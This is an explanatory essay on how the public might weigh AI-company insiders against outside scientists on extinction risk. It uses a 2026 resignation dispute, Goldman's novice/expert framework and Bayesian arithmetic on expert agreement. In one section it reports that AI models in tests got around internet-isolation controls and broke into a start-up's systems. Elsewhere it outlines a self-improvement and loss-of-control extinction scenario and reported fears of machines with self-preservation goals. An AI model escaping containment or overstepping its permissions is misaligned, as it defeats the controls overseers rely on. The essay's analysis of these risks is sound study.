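# When should the public defer to insiders or outsiders on AI risk?

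## What do AI company insiders and outside scientists disagree about?

Scientists disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. Some engineers at the companies that build the most capable systems think it could, and so do some university professors who don't work for those companies. The doubters include AI researchers and people from other fields. Most of the public cannot check these claims, so they have to decide whom to believe on which questions.

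Deference means believing something because a better-placed person believes it, without being able to check it oneself. People defer every day, to a pharmacist about a dose or a surveyor about a roof, and it usually works, partly because pharmacists mostly agree with one another. Experts on AI contradict one another, and commentators tend to sort them by employer. An insider works, or until recently worked, at a company that builds the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An outside scientist, or outsider, is a researcher with relevant knowledge, from AI or another field, who does not work at such a company.

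### The dispute of September and October 2026

On 8 September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, mostly at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and for the last four months or so at Anthropic. In the posts, some of which appear in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. "Self-improving" means that the AI does the research needed to produce the next, stronger AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Coxon wrote that the people who build these systems sincerely think the technology "could kill us all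 by the end of the decade", and that he hears senior people admit in private that they are afraid, even though they speak soberly to the press.

Coxon criticised his two employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, for different reasons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation. He thought Anthropic's staff understood it well but raced anyway, on the theory that no rival would behave as responsibly if it got there first. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, though he did not call it a sham. He told CNN that he is scared of AI that makes itself more intelligent, not of today's models. CTech's *Gambling with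 our lives* reports his argument that preventing a global race may eventually require a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

Researchers had resigned with warnings before, but this time senior current employees agreed in public, the most prominent of them less than two hours later. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making an AI system's behaviour and goals match what people want). He wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put his personal estimate above 10 per cent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes him then narrowing the claim. He considers the risk from present models low and worries about a future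 superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, which he said was moving faster than Anthropic had thought.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, then wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned, and that researchers so far can only nudge models towards better behaviour. Anna Wang, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said the fear was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, also backed Coxon. In July, by Nolan's count, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development.

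The insiders did not all sound equally sure. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know his own probability for literal extinction, though he thought humanity would need a lot of luck at the current pace. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, who had posted a few hours before Coxon that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast and was "honestly not sure". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took a firmer but narrower position. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a blog post in which he argued that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at top speed for much longer. One can accept this claim about responsible speed without holding any view on extinction.

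Anthropic gave a more guarded reply than its researchers did. A spokesperson quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* said the company had always been open about "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and favoured a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to pace its releases.

Two of the most eminent AI researchers outside the companies supported the warning. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that helped to create modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the BBC that a 10 per cent risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, had issued his own warning in May. He fears machines with "preservation goals" of their own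 within ten years, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (2026). The morning after Coxon's posts, Bengio wrote in *Time* that it was "not too late" to steer towards a safer path, according to BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?*.

Other outsiders rejected the warning. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus told Business Insider he took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill all humans. The science writer Philip Ball responded in October with *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, which traces the extinction story to the industry itself. He complains that journalists hardly asked where the claims came from because they assumed that the people who make a technology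 must know it best. He objects to the framing more than to any number, and quotes the linguist Emily Bender's lament about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalled hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. One anecdote proves little, but it is a reminder that insiders have been sure of such things before.

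Politicians and officials also responded. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the episode as a "doom loop". David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, wanted Anthropic to delay its stock market listing until someone had investigated the claims. Neither man is an insider or an outside scientist as this report uses those terms, and their views are more about policy than about how likely a catastrophe is.

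### Who holds which view

| | Alarmed | Unalarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Insider** | **Jacob Coxon** (Anthropic until September 2026): the companies are racing towards an AI that could kill everyone by the end of the decade. **Evan Hubinger** (Anthropic): AI has a better than 10 per cent chance of killing all humans within ten years, though present models pose little risk. | **Yann LeCun** (Meta until the end of 2025): the industry's reliance on large language models may stall progress towards real machine intelligence. |
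| **Outside scientist** | **Geoffrey Hinton** (left Google in 2023): a 10 per cent risk of extinction is a reasonable estimate. **Yoshua Bengio** (founder of the nonprofit LawZero): very intelligent machines that seek their own preservation could wipe out humanity, and there is still time to avoid it. | **Gary Marcus** (AI researcher): AI brings serious dangers, but no realistic scenario ends with every human dead. **Philip Ball** (science writer): the extinction story is the industry's own and deserves a challenge. |

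The top right cell is nearly empty because serving insiders who publicly reject the extinction warnings are hard to find. Even LeCun fits only loosely. He has dismissed talk of extinction for years, but he stopped being Meta's chief AI scientist at the end of 2025. NYU Courant's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) summarises LeCun's view, from a January interview, that large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, will not lead to machines that understand and reason about the physical world. This is a claim about what the technology can do, not about safety. If he is right, the superintelligence that Hubinger fears will not come from the methods the companies now use. But the field has changed a lot since January. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Axios described major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity.

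Elon Musk, who owns a company that builds frontier AI, distrusts the people who gave the warning, perhaps because of their motives, but shares much of their fear. When a researcher called Coxon's thread the start of a public relations operation, Musk agreed and spoke of a "psy op" (Ough, *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, 2026). Yet he has put the risk of extinction as high as 20 per cent (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026).

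The near-empty cell does not measure staff opinion, because Zeteo set out to collect alarmed experts. An engineer who thinks the danger is negligible has little reason to post about it, especially in a week when colleagues are telling tens of millions of readers the opposite. Even 1,300 signatures represent a small share of the workforce at companies with many thousands of employees.

### Where the views part

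Hubinger and Marcus might not differ much about the AI systems on sale today. Hubinger rates the extinction risk from those systems low, and Marcus worries about the cyberattacks they make possible. The extinction argument is about future systems and has several steps. AI takes over the work of improving AI and soon far exceeds human ability. Its developers fail to align or control it. It then kills everyone, either on purpose or as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

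A person can doubt any of these steps and accept the others. LeCun doubts that current methods lead to superintelligence. In his remark, Marcus disputes the last step, from a dangerous machine to human extinction. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, changed his mind about just one step. Semafor notes that he had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe. In September he wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

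Experts who disagree about only one step in an argument can reach very different estimates of the risk of extinction. In an invented example, one expert gives a 50 per cent chance that AI reaches superintelligence within ten years, a 50 per cent chance that its developers then lose control, and a 40 per cent chance that losing control means extinction. Multiplied together, these give a 10 per cent risk. A colleague who agrees about the first two steps but gives only 1 per cent to the last gets 0.25 per cent, which is forty times lower. In a headline the two would appear as an alarmist and a sceptic, although they agree on almost everything that an AI researcher is specially trained to judge.

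The headline numbers also do not always refer to the same event. Hubinger's is for the death of all humans within a decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. Christiano wrote that most people could die. Marcus's denial is about AI killing everybody, so he could maintain it and still accept a fair part of Amodei's 25 per cent.

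Experts also disagree about incidents that have already happened. In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Coxon told *Wired* that incidents like this one helped push him to speak out. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models, during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Anthropic at first described these as failures of operations more than of alignment. After it found a fourth case in September, the company put more weight on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness.

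Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security firm Trail of Bits, says the incidents so far have generally been security incidents, and that better security practice may be the easiest place to start. He declines to predict the future and admits that alignment looks much harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne is less sure that existing practices will be enough, because they were developed to stop human attackers, and thousands of AI agents can work together without rest. Both know a great deal about break-ins, but neither offers a probability of extinction, and Dinaburg's calm about the July incidents doesn't show that he is unworried about the risks in 2036.

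### Why the two labels mislead

Sorting experts by employer makes Hinton and Bengio outsiders, even though they helped found the research that the companies' models are built on. Bengio set up LawZero to work on safer AI "away from commercial pressures", as Fortune (2025) put it. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence, and told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that several concerns had been purely theoretical until the past year. He may well know the published evidence better than most people at the companies do, but he lacks routine access to the companies' unpublished evidence.

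People can also move between insider and outsider overnight, without any change in what they know about AI. Coxon was an Anthropic employee on the morning of 8 September and had left the industry by evening. Christiano became an insider again the same week, when he joined OpenAI's board. After previously working at OpenAI, he had been head of safety at a US government centre that evaluates AI.

The words "until recently" in the definition of an insider deal with this only roughly, because they set no exact cutoff date. Coxon's knowledge of unreleased models was current in September but will go out of date, and quickly at the present rate of change. Hinton counts here as an outsider because his knowledge of Google's unreleased work was more than three years old when he spoke to the BBC. Turner, three months out of Google DeepMind, still counts as an insider.

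A domain expert has specialist knowledge of the subject in question, whether or not they work at an AI company. Hubinger, Bengio and Marcus are domain experts on AI, and Dinaburg is one on computer security. Ball, a science writer, is less clearly a domain expert here, but his argument is about how the public comes to trust technologists, which someone can judge without having trained a model. A superforecaster is a generalist chosen for a measured record of accurate forecasts rather than for knowledge of the subject. The distinction matters because estimating the chance of extinction by 2036 takes both knowledge of AI and skill at forecasting, and having one does not guarantee having the other.

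### Why a layperson cannot check the claims

The obstacle is partly technical. Judging whether the Hugging Face break-in was an early warning or an ordinary lapse requires knowing what the models were told to do, how they reasoned along the way, and how sound the barriers were. Anthropic had the full records of its own incidents and still changed its emphasis within two months, so a reader with only a news summary can't be expected to do better.

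Outsiders also cannot see much of the evidence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) says one reason to take insiders seriously is that they see models the public has not seen, but it also admits that their warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". Both points are fair. OpenAI told reporters in September that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, and no outsider could examine it. Even official testers can lack access to a model before its release, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with one of Anthropic's recent models, according to a City AM report citing the *Financial Times*. Coxon's account of what executives say in private is even harder to verify, because only he can report those conversations.

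Even if the companies published everything, the last difficulty would remain. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the risk, as an insurer does with house fires. Waiting helps only a little. Suppose an alarmed expert puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 per cent, a calm expert puts it at 0.1 per cent, and a layperson thinks each is equally likely to be right. Ten years pass and everyone is still alive. Both experts had thought this outcome likely, the alarmed one at 90 per cent and the calm one at 99.9 per cent. The layperson's confidence in the alarmed expert should therefore fall only from 50 per cent to about 47 per cent, which is 0.9 divided by the sum of 0.9 and 0.999.

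## By what signs can a layperson tell which expert to trust?

Philosophers studied how a layperson should choose between rival experts long before the dispute over AI. Alvin Goldman named this the novice/two-expert problem in *Experts* (2001). A novice hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has to decide whether to believe one more than the other. The novice has no opinion on the subject, or none firm enough to judge the experts by. Scientists have an easier task when judging their colleagues, because they can start from what they already know about the field.

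Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two witnesses disagree about a crime. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asks whether similar checks exist for people who claim expertise.

Goldman defines an expert by truth rather than reputation. An expert holds more true beliefs about a subject, and fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people do, and can also work out true answers to new questions. Being slightly less wrong than a badly misinformed public is not enough. Goldman also separates a subject's primary questions from its secondary ones. In the AI dispute, whether a superintelligence would kill everyone is a primary question, while what evidence exists and what leading researchers make of it are secondary questions. Someone who knows the secondary questions thoroughly but is wrong about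 the primary ones is an expert only in a weak sense. Evan Hubinger and Gary Marcus both know the research, so both are experts in at least the weak sense. But their answers on extinction are so far apart that at most one of them can be an expert on it in the strong sense.

Goldman was replying to another philosopher, John Hardwig, who had called a layperson's trust in experts blind. Hardwig allowed that people learn things from experts, but argued that the layperson lacks the expert's reasons and could not weigh them anyway. Goldman accepts this but thinks Hardwig overlooked that someone who cannot follow an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking they are good. If a stranger in the street states an advanced theorem, a passer-by need not do any mathematics to take into account whether the stranger is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old.

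Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

### What an argument reveals to someone who cannot follow it

Most people see an expert's argument only in a shortened press version, if at all. Those who find the whole argument soon reach statements they cannot check. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the specialism and a novice has no way of knowing whether it is true, and exoteric if a novice can check it, now or later. A statement can be esoteric without containing jargon. Everyone understands "AI could kill all humans", but hardly anyone can tell whether it is true. A statement about how long Jacob Coxon worked at Anthropic is exoteric, because a novice can check it.

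One of the two ways an argument can persuade a novice is through what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification, in which the listener has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. Novices can rarely do this, because many of the premises require specialist knowledge and the rival expert disputes how strongly they support the conclusion.

Indirect argumentative justification relies on how the experts argue. Suppose one expert answers all the evidence her rival offers, while the rival never answers hers. A listener cannot judge whether her answers are good, but the best explanation for the pattern may be that she knows more about the subject, which would make her more likely to be right. Still, she may only have prepared better, or she may know more and be wrong on this question, so Goldman treats doing better in the debate as an inconclusive sign.

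He is even more wary of quick, smooth replies. They may show that an expert has thought about the objections before, but a coached witness can give them too. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide in settings such as adversarial courts, where people pay well for a good manner.

### The letters between Pinker and Alexander

In the autumn of 2026, Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander argued about AI and extinction in a series of open letters. Pinker, a psychologist, has doubted the extinction scenarios in print since 2018. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, helped write "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligence exterminates humanity. Neither man works for an AI company or trained as an AI researcher, so their debate can't show whether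 insiders deserve more trust. But it suits Goldman's indirect method, because both men write well and replied to each other at length.

On 20 September, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they squeeze a complex issue into two sides, reward put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. Alexander (2026) agreed on 6 October, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, that live debates are bad for finding the truth. He wrote that he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable. Although they agree on little else about AI, both men expected live debates to reward the wrong qualities.

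Letters make it easy for a reader to compare a point with its answer. Pinker had listed four arguments, and Alexander set out to answer them in order, starting with the one about intelligence, which he quoted in full. In it, Pinker objects that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that increases from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

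Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will pass humans. He also offered evidence that mental abilities tend to rise together. They do in people, which is the basis of IQ tests, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, other primates and birds. Among AI models, he wrote, the generations that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

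A layperson cannot verify the studies of rats but can check which part of Pinker's argument they address. The studies bear on his claim that intelligence is not one quantity, but not on his claim about observation and experiment, since even a very able machine might need years of laboratory work to learn how a new drug behaves. That second claim needs a separate answer, and a reader can look for one without knowing how to train a model.

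A reader can also test the steps in Alexander's reasoning. Steady improvement does not guarantee that AI will pass human ability, because progress could level off first. Alexander grants that progress will level off eventually, but says that nobody has a compelling argument for placing the limit at any particular point. A layperson can see that this reply is relevant, but judging whether anyone has such an argument requires specialist knowledge.

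Polished writing could mislead a reader of either man. Pinker's reply of 23 November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens by quoting the passage of "AI 2027" in which the machines release their biological weapons. He then remarks that "AI 2027" gave 2027 as the most likely year, "about six weeks from now". The joke is good, and it leaves the impression that a prediction of doom is about to fail. But the quoted passage puts the killing in mid-2030, so 2027 must be the date of some earlier step in the scenario.

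Alexander, too, stretches his opponent's words. He accuses Pinker of having believed, at each stage of AI's progress, that it would not become more intelligent. His evidence includes a 2023 remark in which Pinker doubted that AI would "improve exponentially", but a person can doubt that and still expect a good deal of improvement. Neither slip is much evidence about the danger from AI. Laypeople can check both, though, and a reader who catches them has some reason to compare each man's summaries of the other with the original.

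Counting answered points also has problems. A writer with spare time can always produce one more reply, while a busy researcher who ignores a poor objection appears to have lost the point. Scorers' own opinions also affect the count. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) satirizes this by imagining how the novelist would score the exchange. The fictional Rand puts Pinker ahead by two and a half points to one and deducts half a point from him for length. She awards points mostly for premises she already held, such as a high opinion of human nature. Many real readers probably score the letters much the same way without noticing.

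### Agreement, credentials and interests

A novice who can't settle the matter from the arguments can ask what other experts think. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), for example, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Goldman warns that such numbers count as evidence only to the extent that the experts reached their views with some independence, since a guru's followers add nothing to what the guru has already told us.

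Goldman also sees a credential as a form of agreement. A university that awards a doctorate, or a company that hires a researcher, has judged that the person knows the methods and facts it considers basic. A novice who relies on the credential is therefore relying on whoever awarded it. This works well only in a field whose senior members have shown that they know their subject. Goldman mentions Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise.

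Credentials also support only some of a person's claims. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, Marcus (2026) says that Coxon is well placed to report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic are thinking, but that some of his other claims lie outside his expertise. Marcus complains that the media rarely make this distinction. Coxon's three years of pretraining work are good evidence that he knows how companies train large models, but much weaker evidence that he can estimate the chance of human extinction.

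The same limit applies to the other people in the dispute. Geoffrey Hinton won his Nobel prize for work on neural networks, and Marcus researches AI, not how civilisations end. No institution awards a recognised qualification in forecasting AI catastrophes, so the layperson has to judge how relevant each expert's credentials are to the question. Hinton's prize is highly relevant to whether neural networks can keep improving, but less relevant to how governments would respond to a dangerous machine, which also affects the chance of extinction.

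Even credentials, which should be easy to check, can be misreported. Within two days of Coxon's resignation, Marcus had seen false statements about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, which he thought might have come from an inaccurate AI-generated profile. Someone else had called Coxon an entry-level employee, although he had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Marcus corrected these errors in the article where he rejected Coxon's conclusion. Readers who know nothing about AI can give him some credit for that, because the errors would have helped his side.

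Goldman advises that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, none that the other is, and nothing else to go on, the novice should put more trust in the unbiased one. Bias can distort an honest person's judgement, and it is hardest to see from outside when a whole field shares it. In the AI dispute, people disagree even about whether warnings of danger serve the companies' interests. Some critics say that the firms talk up the danger to advertise the power of their products. Alexander replies that the leaders now giving these warnings gave the same ones before they had companies.

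### Predictions that anyone can check later

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, but checking an expert's past answers seems to require knowing the right answers, which a novice does not know.

His solution is that a statement is esoteric only from a particular position, and that position can change with time. He gives the example of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000 an astronomer could work out whether it would happen, while an ordinary person could only guess. On the day itself the statement will be exoteric, because anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can infer that the forecaster has some special knowledge without learning any astronomy.

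The same reasoning covers repairs and cures. The owner of a broken air conditioner may not know what is wrong with it but can see whether it works after the engineer has left. Goldman adds that success is stronger evidence of expertise when there were many possible answers. Doctors choose among tens of thousands of medicines, so a doctor who regularly picks one that works is unlikely to be guessing. Yes-or-no predictions are much easier to get right by luck. If 1,000 people each answer five such questions by tossing a coin, about 31 will get all five right, so someone singled out for a perfect record may just have been lucky.

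Laypeople can now check an argument about AI that they could not have judged in 2022. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022) that Pinker and Marcus had been more impressed by the blunders of GPT-3, an early language model, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Marcus had noticed that such models failed at simple sums, such as how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander says he predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and that Pinker guessed they would not. Anyone can now test this by asking a chatbot the trophy question.

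Alexander deserves credit for that prediction, but it was about what AI would be able to do, not whether AI would kill anyone. Laypeople can never usefully check a prediction of extinction, because nobody would be left if it came true. They can only check experts' predictions of nearer events and then decide how much success on those should count when judging predictions of extinction.

The other difficulty is that novices can seldom check an expert's track record. Goldman points out that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. He suggests extending trust from the few people whose record is known to others connected with them. Experts who have proved themselves have probably passed on some of their knowledge to the people they trained, and their opinions of other specialists are worth having. A layperson impressed by what Hinton and Yoshua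 Bengio achieved with neural networks could reasonably place some trust in their former students, at least on that subject.

### Honesty and accountability to other experts

Ten years after Goldman, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed her own criteria in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). As Neil Levy explains in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), she was responding to a worry about democracy: citizens depend on experts for a great deal, which seems to threaten the idea that the citizens govern. She argues that they can govern well enough if they can tell reliable experts from unreliable ones, even when they cannot judge the science. She asks laypeople to consider a person's expertise, honesty and accountability to other experts, and then whether the experts have reached a consensus.

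Her criteria of expertise and consensus correspond roughly to Goldman's credentials and agreement. Her criterion of honesty adds to his advice about interests, because a record of misquoting opponents or misreporting results shows that a person has misled others, not just that they had a motive to. A researcher with valuable company shares may have a spotless record, while one with no money at stake may often misquote people. Part of the quarrel between Pinker and Alexander is about honesty. Alexander accused Pinker of spreading personal attacks on people who worry about AI, and Pinker denied calling him names. A layperson can read Pinker's old posts and form a view.

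Accountability, which Anderson calls epistemic responsibility, means that experts open their claims to scrutiny by other specialists and respond when those specialists find mistakes. Repeating a claim that others have publicly refuted, without answering them, counts against an expert. Levy treats this as Anderson's version of Goldman's test of who argues better. But passing Anderson's test depends on conduct over years rather than in a single exchange, so one polished letter is not enough.

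On AI, this criterion favours outsiders in one respect. When Bengio and other scientists argue from published evidence, anyone who has read it can correct them. Outside experts cannot correct insiders who argue from unreleased models or private conversations, however honest those insiders are. The problem is the same whether an employee says an unreleased model is safe or frightening. Insiders therefore tend to be least accountable on the subjects where they have the most private knowledge. A company can reduce the problem by publishing more. Anthropic, for example, disclosed break-ins by its own models and later revised its explanation of them, which gave outside specialists something to examine.

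Experts disagree about the risk of extinction, so consensus offers little help on that question. It may help with narrower claims. Hubinger at Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki at OpenAI work for rival companies, and both say that nobody has solved alignment. Artem Dinaburg, the security researcher who attributes the recent incidents mostly to security failures, also thinks alignment looks very hard. A layperson has better reason to believe that alignment is unsolved than to believe any particular number for the risk.

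### Can laypeople apply these tests?

Levy does not think laypeople can use such criteria as Goldman and Anderson hoped. He accepts that the criteria are sensible and that people already use something like them every day, but he objects that people who end up trusting the wrong experts use them too. Someone who rejects climate science can also point to fluent arguments, people with science doctorates who agree, and suspicious motives on the other side. The criteria were supposed to show what this person is doing wrong, but Levy thinks only someone who already knows a good deal about the field can use them to see it.

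Levy is especially critical of judging experts by how well they argue. Fluent rebuttals show that a speaker knows the debate and has rhetorical skill, but an industry's hired advocate may have plenty of both. He expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater.

Levy argues that agreement among experts, though it seems a more solid sign, leads back to the same difficulty. Dissenters usually admit that most experts are against them and blame groupthink. To reject that charge, a layperson has to know whether the experts depend on one another too much. Scientists always depend heavily on one another, trusting co-authors whose work they could not repeat and dropping whole lines of research because colleagues have given up on them. How much dependence is healthy varies by field, and Levy thinks only people who know a field well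 can tell. If many researchers at Anthropic fear extinction, for example, an outsider reading their posts cannot easily tell whether they learned the same thing from the same evidence or picked up the fear from one another.

Levy compares the layperson who tries to settle such matters to an expert who commits epistemic trespassing by passing judgement outside their own field. Trespassers tend to be confident and unreliable, and he thinks laypeople who use the criteria to choose between experts will be at least as unreliable. He thinks people can use the criteria only to extend trust they already have. A reader who has followed Alexander's blog for ten years will find his letter convincing and think better of the researchers he cites, while an admirer of Pinker's books will find it unconvincing and think worse of them. Whether either reader ends up trusting the right experts depends on whom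 they trusted to begin with.

He concludes that philosophers should stop trying to solve the novice/expert problem and should promote better trust instead. For AI, that presumably means putting less effort into teaching the public to judge experts and more into building institutions that deserve its trust, such as independent testers with real access to unreleased models. The advice is sensible, but such institutions take years to build, and people must form opinions in the meantime.

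Goldman's paper offers a partial reply. He asks whether a novice can be justified in accepting one expert's view outright, or in giving one expert somewhat more credence than the other. The second standard is much lower, and weak evidence can meet it. Suppose the better-informed side looks better to lay readers in 60 per cent of exchanges. An undecided reader who sees one side argue better should then be 60 per cent confident that it is the better informed. If a separate sign of the same strength, such as a record of honest quotation, favours the same side, the reader's confidence should rise to about 69 per cent. It should stay at 60 per cent if both signs have the same cause, such as a careful editor.

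The reply works only if the figure is above 50 per cent. At exactly 50, the reader would learn nothing from the exchange. If Levy is right that practised debaters regularly outperform experts in debate, the figure could be below 50, in which case readers who leaned towards the winner would more often favour the wrong side. So a layperson should give little weight to eloquence, and can give more to signs that are harder to fake.

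Dated predictions are the best of these signs, because a layperson can check them without knowing the field. Levy's worry still applies to some extent, since someone has to choose which predictions to check. Alexander chose the examples of Pinker's forecasts in his letter, and he had no reason to include any that came true. A fairer test would put the same questions to both sides in advance and publish all the answers. Pinker suggested something similar when he turned down the debate. He wrote that he too liked bets, but that they should be about verifiable predictions rather than which speaker persuades an audience.

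## How much should the number of experts on each side count?

Laypeople who cannot judge the experts individually may count them instead, and each side can cite a number. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI will soon improve faster than people can understand or control it. Doubters can cite a headline from the anonymous blog Intelligibberish, *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026).

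Goldman supports his warning about gurus and their followers by calculating when one more expert's agreement should raise a novice's confidence.

### When another expert's agreement is evidence

Goldman's argument uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a belief when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to follow in odds. A layperson who gives a claim a 10 per cent chance of being true gives it odds of 1 to 9. The layperson then multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

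Suppose an expert endorses claims of this kind with probability 0.7 when they are true and 0.3 when they are false. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 divided by 0.3, or about 2.33. If the odds that a claim is true start at 1 to 9, a probability of 10 per cent, one endorsement raises them to 2.33 to 9, a probability of about 21 per cent.

Then a second expert endorses the claim. Call the claim H, the first expert's endorsement X and the second expert's endorsement Y. The likelihood ratio for both endorsements together is a product of two fractions:

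$$\frac{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid H)}{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The fraction just after the equals sign is the 2.33 that the layperson has already used. The last fraction is all that the second expert adds. It is the probability that the second expert agrees with the first if the claim is true, divided by the probability that they agree if it is false. If agreement is more likely when the claim is true, the fraction is above 1 and the layperson's confidence should rise. The fraction is 1, and confidence should stay the same, if agreement is equally likely either way.

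A guru's blind follower is certain to agree with the guru, whether the guru is right or wrong, so the fraction is 1 divided by 1 and the follower's agreement adds nothing. This holds even though the follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, since they believe all the same things. Goldman shows that someone who goes along with the guru 80 per cent of the time, regardless of the truth, also adds nothing, because 0.8 divided by 0.8 is 1.

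At the other extreme, two experts' opinions are conditionally independent, meaning that only the truth of the matter explains why they tend to agree. The second endorsement then counts for the full 2.33, like the first. Most real experts probably fall in between. In the middle column below, each follower tosses a coin, repeating the leader's view on heads and judging for themselves on tails.

| Experts endorsing the claim | All independent | One leader, the rest copy half the time | One leader, the rest copy always |
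|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 38% | 25% | 21% |
| 3 | 59% | 31% | 21% |
| 4 | 77% | 37% | 21% |
| 5 | 88% | 43% | 21% |

Five endorsements can therefore justify either 88 per cent or 21 per cent confidence, and a layperson who knows only the number of endorsements cannot tell which.

Experts who reject a claim count in the same way as those who endorse it. If five experts endorse the claim, three equally reliable experts reject it and all eight are independent, three endorsements cancel the three rejections, and the layperson's probability for the claim is 38 per cent. If the five are instead a leader and four blind followers, they count as one opinion against three, and the probability falls to 2 per cent. If the five are independent but two of the three doubters merely follow the third, it rises to 77 per cent. Goldman accordingly denies that a layperson must side with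 the larger group. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, he would not advise a novice to believe the creationists, because he thinks they depend more on their leaders.

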